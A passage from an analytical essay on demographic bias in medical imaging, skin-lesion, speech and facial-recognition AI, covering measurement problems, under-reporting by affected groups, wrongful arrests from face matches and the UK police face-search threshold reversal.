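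Only the collection from a Boston hospital recorded race and insurance. In that collection, false negatives were more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In a collection from a government research hospital, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead, although the test had few images from the oldest patients.

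Radiologists had written a report on each X-ray, and software had turned the reports into labels. The radiologist could have missed a disease, or the software could have misread the report. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had studied how well the labelling software worked for different groups. They also cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups, including Black patients with chronic lung disease. If the radiologists missed more disease in those groups too, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones, as in the table at the start of this section. But if the software wrongly labelled many healthy women as ill, a model that correctly called them healthy would appear to miss disease, making the measured gap for women larger than the true one.

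Even with perfect labels, the gaps would be hard to interpret, because when some groups are ill more often than others, different measures of error can favour different groups. Suppose 500 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones are ill. A program misses 100 of the ill older patients (20 per cent) and 40 of the ill younger ones (40 per cent), so by this measure it is worse for the young. It also correctly clears 400 healthy older patients and 855 healthy younger ones. Of all the patients it clears, 20 per cent of the older ones are ill and only about 4 per cent of the younger ones, so by this second measure it is worse for the old.

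Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their results. Among patients whom a model had cleared, the share who were really ill tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. They cite a mathematical result that no imperfect program can equalise both of these measures and the false positive rate across groups with different rates of disease.

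They also noticed that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Random noise would have increased both, so they concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups. Noise is indeed a poor explanation, but differing disease rates could produce the same pattern. A model will tend to give lower scores to people who resemble a mostly healthy group. With one threshold for everybody, it will miss more of that group's ill members and wrongly flag fewer of its healthy ones. This is a good explanation for the age gap, since far fewer patients under 20 were ill. It is less clear how much of the racial gap it explains.

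Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a gap in missed disease matters whatever its cause, because a patient the program clears may wait longer to see a doctor. This seems right for a program that decides who is seen first. A hospital could reduce the gap by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would have to know every patient's group, and some groups would get more false alarms. Each added category also multiplies the number of thresholds.

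### Skin disease on dark skin

Skin diseases allow a better check because a pathologist can examine a tissue sample. Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin-disease programs on a varied set of photographs with diagnoses confirmed this way. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, reports that the programs did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on targeted images reduced the gap. The photographs came from Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. There were 656, in three skin-tone groups, according to *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*. That averages about 219 per group, so estimates for any particular disease within a group will be imprecise.

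*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined several other studies and found a similar pattern, with an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin. It attributes this largely to a shortage of dark skin in the training data, and the benefit of further training supports that explanation. Many other factors also affect accuracy. The same analysis found the best results in specialist clinics and the worst with smartphones. In a 2019 competition described in the dermoscopy review, the best program's accuracy, averaged across diagnoses, fell from 82.0 per cent on familiar kinds of images to 58.8 per cent on a set that better reflected the variety seen in clinics.

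The tissue samples matter because they do not depend on how well a dermatologist can judge a photograph. If dermatologists find a disease harder to recognise on dark skin and also label the photographs by eye, their mistakes enter both the training data and the test, and a program that reproduces those mistakes could get a perfect score.

A pathologist sees only the lesions that a doctor decided to sample, so a collection of tissue samples can't include a melanoma that every doctor dismissed. Arterial blood has the same limitation, since doctors normally take it from patients they are already worried about. The most reliable reference answers therefore tend to come from people already suspected of being ill, and a group that doctors underdiagnose will have fewer of these answers.

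The labels for skin tone can be wrong too. Researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which its creator did not design as a general measure of skin tone. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that comparative studies have questioned the scale's validity and repeatability. If raters randomly put some dark-skinned patients in a lighter group, the measured gap between the groups will usually be smaller than the real one.

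### Corrections that fail at another hospital

Developers can train a model to have similar error rates across groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these corrections still work when a model is used at another hospital. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods.

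A model can infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray, and it may use them as shortcuts. If enlarged hearts are more common among a hospital's older patients, for example, a model can improve its guesses by detecting old age. Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information each model's internal features contained. Models with more of it tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. This doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the gaps, because a model can contain information without using it.

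Corrections for gaps between patient groups worked well on new images from the same hospital. Uncorrected models for detecting enlarged hearts had false negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two methods closed this gap with little change in overall AUC. One gave more weight to the group with the worst results, and the other penalised the model for keeping features that revealed a patient's group.

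Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller gaps between age groups in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping had negative correlations, and three more had only weak positive ones.

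In one example, a model trained at Stanford was moved to Boston. At Stanford, it missed disease about equally often in women and men. In Boston, its false negative rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A hospital that relied on the developer's test would not have known about this gap.

The hospitals may have differed in their reference answers as well as their patients. 40 per cent of the Boston images were labelled as showing no disease, compared with 10 per cent of the Stanford images. Stanford's patients may have been sicker, or its radiologists may have reported more minor findings. Without a better measure of disease than the radiologists' reports, it is hard to tell how much of a new gap comes from the model and how much from the labels.

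Yang and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot test at other hospitals choose an accurate model whose features reveal the least about patients' demographics. On average across 42 comparisons, this led to smaller gaps between groups in new settings than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developers' own data. But sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, so removing it from a model can discard useful information. Among models that detect whether an X-ray shows any disease, the fairer ones also did worse on other measures, including how evenly calibrated they were between groups.

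None of these methods can correct the labels. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who equalised false negative rates would not change the first program, because its rates already match. If the developer equalised false positive rates instead, the perfect program would have to miss some of the disease in group B.

Newer imaging models still have large gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model trained on images and text together. On the Boston collection, its rate of missed disease differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Its gaps between groups were also larger than those of board-certified radiologists, which suggests that the model was adding to whatever bias the experts had. But if other radiologists supplied the reference answers,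 the comparison may make the radiologists look better than they are, because mistakes they all make would not count as errors.

### What device makers disclose

Hospitals often have little information about whether a device will work for their own patients. According to Yang and colleagues, the FDA does not require companies to test clinical AI on outside data and relies on the companies' own assessments. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 4 per cent of approved AI devices come with any information on race or ethnicity. Oximeters, which the FDA has specifically recommended testing on different skin tones, come with information on race more often.

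The rules for AI may change sooner than those for oximeters. The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and Taylor reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Publishing results by race would help with some of the failures in this section, but it would not have exposed the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the results by race for the program they studied looked fine when checked against patients' bills. A hospital would also have needed to know that the bills were the reference answer, and whether anyone had compared them with the patients' health.

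## Why the people a system fails are seldom heard

A fault that testing misses can still be discovered after release if the people it affects complain. Premise 4 of the explanation from absence is that this tends not to happen, either because those people don't complain or because their complaints don't reach anyone who could fix the fault.

### From an error to a complaint

Suppose a clinic uses a program to transcribe appointments, and the program drops the word "not" from a patient's refusal to take tablets. The vendor will hear about it only if five things happen. The patient has to notice the error, which means reading her notes. She has to trace it to the program instead of blaming the doctor. She has to know where to complain. She has to think a complaint is worth the time and the risk of annoying her doctor. Finally, somebody has to believe her and count the complaint. If a receptionist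 believes her and corrects the note, that solves her problem, but the vendor won't learn of the error unless he passes it on.

The reporting rate is the share of errors that get through all five steps. For any group,

expected reports = uses × error rate × reporting rate.

In this invented example, the program serves group B much worse than group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
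| Error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected reports | 200 | 20 |
| Reports per 10,000 uses | 2 | 2 |

B suffers half as many errors as A but sends a tenth as many reports. A careful manager might allow for B's smaller numbers by dividing each group's reports by its uses, but she would find that both groups complain equally often per use, although B's error rate is five times as high. If B's reporting rate were any lower, the program would seem to work better for B than for A.

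Several modest obstacles can together produce a fivefold difference in reporting rates, because the chances of getting through each step multiply. If B's members were 28 per cent less likely than A's to get through each of the five steps, their reporting rate would be about a fifth of A's (0.72^5 ≈ 0.19).

If two groups use a program equally often but one meets, say, three times as many errors, that group will send more complaints unless its members are at most a third as likely to report each error. People who meet errors constantly also have more practice at noticing them and more reason to be annoyed. So the claim that badly served groups are seldom heard needs evidence.

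### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers disappointed by a product can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. The customers who care most about quality, who would have made the best complainers, may also leave first.

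When a company trains its system on data from its users, people who leave also take their data with them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what can happen next. Their model runs in rounds:

1. Each group of users experiences an average loss, R, which measures how badly the system serves them.
2. A fraction of the group, ν(R), stays. The higher the loss, the smaller the fraction.
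3. Some new users, b, join the group.
4. The developers retrain the system on data from everyone who is now using it, and choose the version with the lowest average loss.

If a group has λ users in one round, it will therefore have

λ × ν(R) + b

in the next. A group that has shrunk relative to the others counts for less in the average, so the retrained system will tend to serve it worse, and more of its members will leave.

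In one of their examples, a program has a single setting, which everyone in group A wants at −1 and everyone in group B wants at 1. A user's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and what that user wants. The fraction of a group that stays each round is e^(−R), where R is the group's loss. If the groups are the same size, retraining puts the setting at 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37 per cent of each group stays. With 1,000 newcomers to each group per round, both would hold steady at about 1,580 users.

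But suppose A happens to start with 1,700 users and B with 1,460. The model then gives these figures:

| Round | A's users | B's users | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,460 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1,990 | 1,340 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 1,160 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

B's share of the users falls from 46 to 28 per cent in 20 rounds, even though equal numbers from both groups keep trying the program. The setting eventually reaches almost exactly the point A wants.

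This doesn't always happen. For two groups that start out equal in size and loss, the condition that Hashimoto and colleagues derive for a small gap to grow can be written as

ν + s × |ν′| > 1.

Here ν is the fraction of users who stay, |ν′| is how steeply that fraction falls as loss rises, and s is how much a group's loss rises as the group shrinks and the other grows. Suppose B is 1 per cent below its steady size. In the next round, a shortfall of ν per cent carries over through the users who stay, and the extra loss drives away a further s × |ν′| per cent. In the example, ν and |ν′| are both 0.37 and s is 2, so the sum is about 1.1 and a small gap grows by about 10 per cent per round.

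The gap will not grow in this way if people can't leave, because then |ν′| is zero. For example, an employee can't leave a program her company chose, though her employer then also loses one of the signs that something is wrong. The gap also won't grow in this way if the system can serve one group well without serving the other worse, because then s is close to zero. This second exception may be important because a large neural network may have room to serve both groups well, while a program with one setting has to trade them off against each other.

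Hashimoto and colleagues also tried to measure how real people would respond. They trained autocomplete programs on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English from 10 to 90 per cent. Paid participants used the programs to retype tweets in that dialect or in standard American English, then reported whether they would keep using the programs. The researchers fed 1,000 of these responses into their model. In the model, about 70 per cent of the minority dialect's users stayed with ordinary training. About 85 per cent stayed with a method that gives extra weight to the cases with the highest losses, with slightly worse results for the other group. That method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group, so it could help groups that nobody has labelled.

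However, the researchers assigned the dialects, so participants didn't necessarily speak them. Participants also only said whether they thought they would leave, and a simulation supplied the rest. The study shows that the spiral is possible and when to expect it, but not that it has happened to a product on sale.

### Users who adapt

People can also keep using a system that fails them, say nothing and change their own behaviour. Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 African Americans to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. The study found that recognition errors made Black users feel "othered", and 28 of the 30 had changed the way they spoke to get better results. One explained that it usually helped to talk clearly and avoid "slang words like my regular talk". Some gave up and did the task by hand, for example by opening the timer themselves. Five blamed the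 errors on their own way of speaking, such as talking too fast, and people who blame themselves are unlikely to complain to the manufacturer.

The researchers deliberately recruited people who used voice technology regularly, had run into errors and thought the way they spoke was the reason, so the 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African Americans in general. But the result suggests how a company could misread its own records. Suppose a program gets 25 of every 100 commands wrong when a customer speaks naturally and 10 wrong when she speaks carefully. Once she has learned to speak carefully, the records will show a loyal customer whose error rate has fallen from 25 to 10 per cent, although the program hasn't improved.

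If the company then trains on its customers' recordings, the recordings will contain less of the dialect than the customers use with their friends. The share of data that Hashimoto and colleagues model could therefore shrink even if no customers left.

The participants cared, and they seem to have had plenty to report once someone asked. They filled in hundreds of open-ended answers and recorded 240 videos for the researchers to analyse, and one offered voice samples to help companies understand how her dialect differs. But they received $150 each, so this is weak evidence about what people would report unprompted.

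### Errors that look like savings

In the cases so far, the company's records fail to show an error. Records can also count an error as a success.

India's public distribution system provides subsidised food through local shops, and many shops first check a customer's fingerprint against a national identity database to stop people from collecting rations in someone else's name. A false negative, or missed match, turns away a customer who is entitled to food. In the accounts, she can look just like an impostor, because in both cases there is no match and the shop keeps the grain. If a month's checks turn away 80 impostors and 20 entitled customers, the government saves 100 rations, and it would save more with a fingerprint reader that missed more matches.

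Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used large randomized and natural experiments to study reforms that introduced stricter biometric checks in the country's largest social protection programme. Corruption fell, so less of the benefit went to people who had no right to it. But between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. An official looking only at the savings would have seen the drop in corruption, and might well have counted some of the benefits denied to legitimate beneficiaries as part of it.

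The experiments could reveal the losses without relying on complaints because they compared people under the new rules with similar people under the old ones. The figure covers the effects of everything the reforms changed, not only fingerprints that the readers failed to match. Some people may also have lost their benefits only briefly.

The Indian government has responded to reports of exclusion by saying that shops must not refuse people food because a fingerprint check failed, and should confirm their identity another way. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the shopkeeper following it and the customer knowing about it. A shopkeeper who ignores the rule leaves no record of doing so, and the customer then has to persuade an official that a system whose figures look excellent has made a mistake.

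### Subjects who are not users

A system's user operates it, and its subject is the person it assesses. Someone who dictates a message is both. In a police face search, the officer is the user and the person in the matching photograph is the subject. A false positive, or wrong match, harms the subject, but the vendor's customer is the police force.

People may not know that someone has used an AI system on them, and they can't switch to another. Some also have good reasons not to complain. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes US immigration agents scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app during an operation in Minnesota. Migrants whom the app misidentified would presumably hesitate to complain to the agency that might deport them.

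A June 2026 lawsuit describes how a subject's complaint can fail even when he makes it immediately. The details below are allegations from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), not findings. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran pictures of him through Florida's shared face-search system. The lawsuit alleges these were probably phone photographs of a screen showing the security footage. The office then reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

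The investigating officer phoned Dillon and, as Dillon remembers it, said he was looking at a mugshot and video footage and was convinced that Dillon was the man. Dillon replied that he had never visited the city and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police, and the people he spoke to thought the officer's call sounded like a hoax or a scam. Eight months later, a deputy arrested him at home. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024.

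Dillon noticed the error at once and complained through two routes, but nobody believed him. One reason is that the match had produced what looked like independent evidence. An officer showed the restaurant's manager photographs of Dillon and five other men. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the culprit, while the police had picked the others because they resembled Dillon. He was therefore likely to look most like the man she remembered, and she chose him. More than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests from face matches in the United States involved a line-up like this.

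The case is evidence about what happens to subjects of any race. It doesn't show that false matches fall on a particular racial group, since police described the man in the footage as white. It also partly supports the rival explanation of neglect, because the department's own policy described matches as "strictly investigative leads" and the lawsuit alleges that the officer left Dillon's denial out of the warrant application. The vendor might not even regard the match as a fault, since a search program will often return a lookalike if the culprit isn't in the database.

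#### Were the arrested people told?

The application for Dillon's arrest warrant mentioned the face match, but many suspects never learn that there was one. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Miami police ran 2,500 searches in four years, which led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of those arrested learned that police had used the technology, according to the newspaper's figures as quoted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The department replied that in some of those cases it had used the software for purposes other than identifying someone.

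Most of those 186 arrests may have been correct, and innocent people have more reason than guilty ones to find out how the police identified them. So the share of wrongly matched people who learn of the match could be higher than 1 in 16. But those who don't learn of it can't trace the error to the software, even if they protest their innocence.

Even people who know that an AI system failed them may not be heard. Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent 33 days in jail there and another 50 in Jacksonville over a stolen car. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*, his wife recalls officers telling the couple that the software had found an "85% match". His timecards showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles from the crime, but prosecutors didn't drop the case until May 2026. When the station asked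 the sheriff's office whether prosecutors had dismissed other cases because of bad matches, it replied that it was working on an answer, which suggests it had no count ready. In September, Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that the sheriff's officers had also implicated another innocent man, a 38-year-old whom she calls "Nick".

The ACLU of Florida lists the month of arrest and the month of the first press report for 12 other wrongful arrests around the country. The gap ranges from two months to almost five years, with a median of nine or ten months. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. The true delays are probably longer, because the list leaves out cases the press has not yet reported.

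Florida's face recognition system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, yet there are 15 known wrongful arrests from false matches nationwide. We can't tell from the number of known cases whether false matches rarely lead to an arrest or whether few of the resulting arrests come to light.

### Inferring the reports that nobody made

City governments have the same problem with fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports fewer of them than another, it may have fewer fallen trees or fewer people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a tree has fallen, and the rate of further reports about the same tree then shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report things.

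Suppose that a city learns of 100 fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods, and counts further reports for ten days after each first one. That makes 1,000 tree-days of observation in each place. If 200 more reports arrive from the first neighbourhood, its reporting rate is

200 / 1,000 = 0.2 reports per tree per day.

If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, the expected wait for the first one is one divided by that rate, or five days. If only 50 more reports arrive from the second neighbourhood, its rate is 0.05 a day and the expected wait is 20 days. The city can estimate this wait without knowing when any of the trees fell.

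The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between 2017 and 2020. They accounted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk an inspector assigned to it.

| Problem | Average wait for a report in Manhattan | In Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewers or pavements | 111 days | 221 days |

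Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes, and slower where more were Black. It was slightly faster where more were Hispanic, so slower reporting didn't always go with disadvantage. The neighbourhoods that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so a simple count of incidents would not have revealed their faster reporting.

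This is good evidence that reporting rates can differ a lot between groups facing similar problems, but it comes only from reports about trees. The method also needs several people to come across the same problem independently. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bedbugs in a flat. A garbled transcript or a refused ration is usually private too. The method might work better for faults than for individual errors, since many users can run into the same fault independently. The researchers suggest applying it to software bug reports.

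### Failures that become public quickly

Some failures do reach the public quickly. Randal Quran Reid's wrongful arrest in Georgia was in the news within two months. The developer of the captioning software that misidentified celebrities heard from many customers. Organised groups can also bypass the five steps by testing a system themselves, as the American Civil Liberties Union did when it ran members of Congress through Amazon's face-matching program. The audits of face classification and speech recognition didn't depend on complaints either.

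One public case can make later ones easier to trace. Action News Jax had reported on Dillon in July 2025, so it could present Richardson's arrest as the second of its kind and ask the sheriff's office about others. Publicity can also change the rules. Detroit police made three of the early wrongful arrests, and the city now prohibits arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. At least 20 American jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

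Disadvantaged groups sometimes use official channels more than other groups do. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalised communities tended to use formal channels to get government resources, while dominant groups used informal ones. A count of formal complaints there might overstate the marginalised groups' share of the problems.

So premise 4 is false if it means that badly served groups always go unheard. It is more plausible for errors that are minor, private or invisible to the person affected. A reporter can more easily write a story about an innocent man in jail than about someone who has to repeat a command to her phone. Even in serious cases, the ordinary channels may fail until the press steps in. According to Dillon's lawsuit, his mugshot stayed on the county's website after prosecutors dropped the charges, until a television reporter intervened. News of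 a failure also doesn't guarantee a repair. British police, for example, kept using a face-search system with a known error.

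## British police face searches, a known error that stayed in use

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, they can search those photographs for similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month.

By September 2024, police chiefs knew that the search software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They made a change that reduced the problem, but reversed the change a month later. A disaggregated evaluation had found the problem, so the tests were not to blame for this deployment failure.

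### Who knew, and when

Face search was added to the database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the later tests. The Home Office, the department responsible for policing, bought the software from the company Cognitec. Its own tests in 2022 found that the upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

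In winter 2023 the government commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. News of the results spread slowly.

| Date | Who learned of the bias |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Home Office officials, from draft findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data |
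| 4 December 2025 | The public |

The dates for officials and ministers come from *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

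### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that used about ten photographs of each of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

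In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, so there was a correct match to find. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one match above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
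| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate of 5.5 per cent for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent, but even 5 per cent is far above the rate for white people.

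Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio is unreliable because the figure for white women at the 0.80 setting seems to come from one woman's photographs. At 0.75, where there were more errors, the rate for Black women was 12 times the rate for white women.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so a search has many more chances to find a lookalike. The database also has a different mix of people. If its photographs follow the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did, but more than 400 times as many of white men. At a given threshold, false positives are therefore probably more common in real searches than in the test, but the ratio between groups' false positive rates may be smaller.

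The laboratory estimated whose custody photographs would come up as wrong matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, using a threshold of 0.70 and the test's balanced database. Black women made up 1 per cent of arrests but 9 per cent of the top-ranked wrong matches. Asian men made up 7 per cent of arrests and 27 per cent of these matches, while white men made up 69 and 29 per cent. The laboratory also notes that most wrong matches come from the same group as the search picture, so the mix of people police search for can affect who gets listed more than the software's bias does.

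### A month at the higher threshold

After learning of the results, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The council accepted that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the following month.

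The drop in possible matches doesn't show how many correct matches were lost, because a possible match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90 per cent of the false positives and lost fewer than 2 per cent of the true matches. Even at 0.90, the software found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database.

If real searches behaved the same way and the council raised the threshold to no more than 0.90, at most about 15 per cent of searches can have had a true match to find, because only 14 per cent returned anything after the change (0.14 / 0.919). Before the change, 56 per cent of searches had returned possible matches, so almost three-quarters of those would have listed only the wrong people.

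But results may be quite different in real searches. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and the faces large, while a picture from a security camera may be blurred or taken from above. Poor pictures tend to get lower scores even when the match is right, so the higher threshold may have excluded many correct matches. If so, the forces had good reason to complain.

Counting how many of the extra matches led to the right person would settle the question. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives a rough indication. It found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2 per cent. But the figure covers searches of both the Police National Database and a separate database of child abuse images, and officers may not have recorded every success.

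The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but there are some clues. The Home Office states that at "the operational setting used by police" the software finds over 99 per cent of true matches. In the test, it did so at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, but not at 0.85. The laboratory also wrote that it should examine thresholds within the range police use, and it chose 0.80 for its analysis of false positives.

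*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives more recent figures. Citing the police inspectorate, it reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That rate would be surprising if police had gone back to the setting that produced 14 per cent.

So the threshold in December 2025 was probably 0.80 or lower. The exact setting matters because the test's false positive rate for Black women rose from 9.9 per cent at 0.80 to 38.5 per cent at 0.75. The Home Office said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances", but by its own account those circumstances occurred at the setting police were using.

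### The police defence and the inspection

The Home Office and the police argue that human review protects people from the software's mistakes. A trained operator looks at every possible match, and an investigating officer then checks any that the operator confirms. Search results count as intelligence, not evidence, so officers must look for other support for a match before they act on it. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

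They also say the searches help police identify suspects faster, and sometimes identify missing or dead people. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the inspectorate to investigate.

This argument is serious because a wrong match does little harm to the person in the photograph if an operator dismisses it within seconds, while a missed match could leave a violent offender free. A low threshold might be the right choice if the review is good enough. The laboratory's test didn't measure the effect of human review, so its results don't show whether it is.

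The inspectorate looked at the review itself. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage of the November inspection report, relays these findings:

- Some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence.
- Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match.
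- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action.
- Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches. Ben Russell, the council's lead on facial recognition, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

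The inspectors found inappropriate action in only a small number of cases, so the review may well work most of the time. But it is less dependable than the Home Office described, and it may be weaker for some groups. The software selects people who look alike, and people are generally worse at telling apart faces of other races. White reviewers might therefore dismiss fewer of the wrong matches for Black women.

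The lack of reported wrongful arrests is only modestly reassuring. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match, and without a log it would be hard to find out. The APCC, the association of the commissioners who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to "luck" more than "design" (APCC, 2025). In April 2026, a briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, linked the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man that January.

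### Whose complaint reached the council

Police operators had a very good feedback channel. They noticed at once that searches were returning less, they knew why, and they could complain to the body that had set the threshold. They got the decision reversed in about a month.

The people in the photographs had nothing like this. They don't use the system, and someone whom an operator considers as a match and rejects will probably never find out. Many have no reason to expect police to search their photograph. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people never charged with a crime, and the inspectors found custody photographs that forces should have deleted. According to the APCC statement, the authorities did not share what they knew with the affected communities either.

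The measure of success made this worse, because a wrong match counts as a possible match until somebody rules it out. A threshold that produces more errors can therefore look more productive. India's ration shops had a similar problem, because turning away an entitled customer looked like a saving.

Neglect explains this case better than absence does. The model of repeated fixing assumes that developers repair every fault they find, but here the people in charge found one and left it in place for more than a year. They may also have had an easier repair available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias, though it has an interest in saying so.

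Still, the neglect may be partly because the wrongly listed people were absent from the feedback channels. The council had to weigh a loss its own officers could describe in detail against a harm no force had reported. If a few hundred of the people wrongly listed had also been able to complain that month, the decision might have been harder to reverse.

### What has changed since

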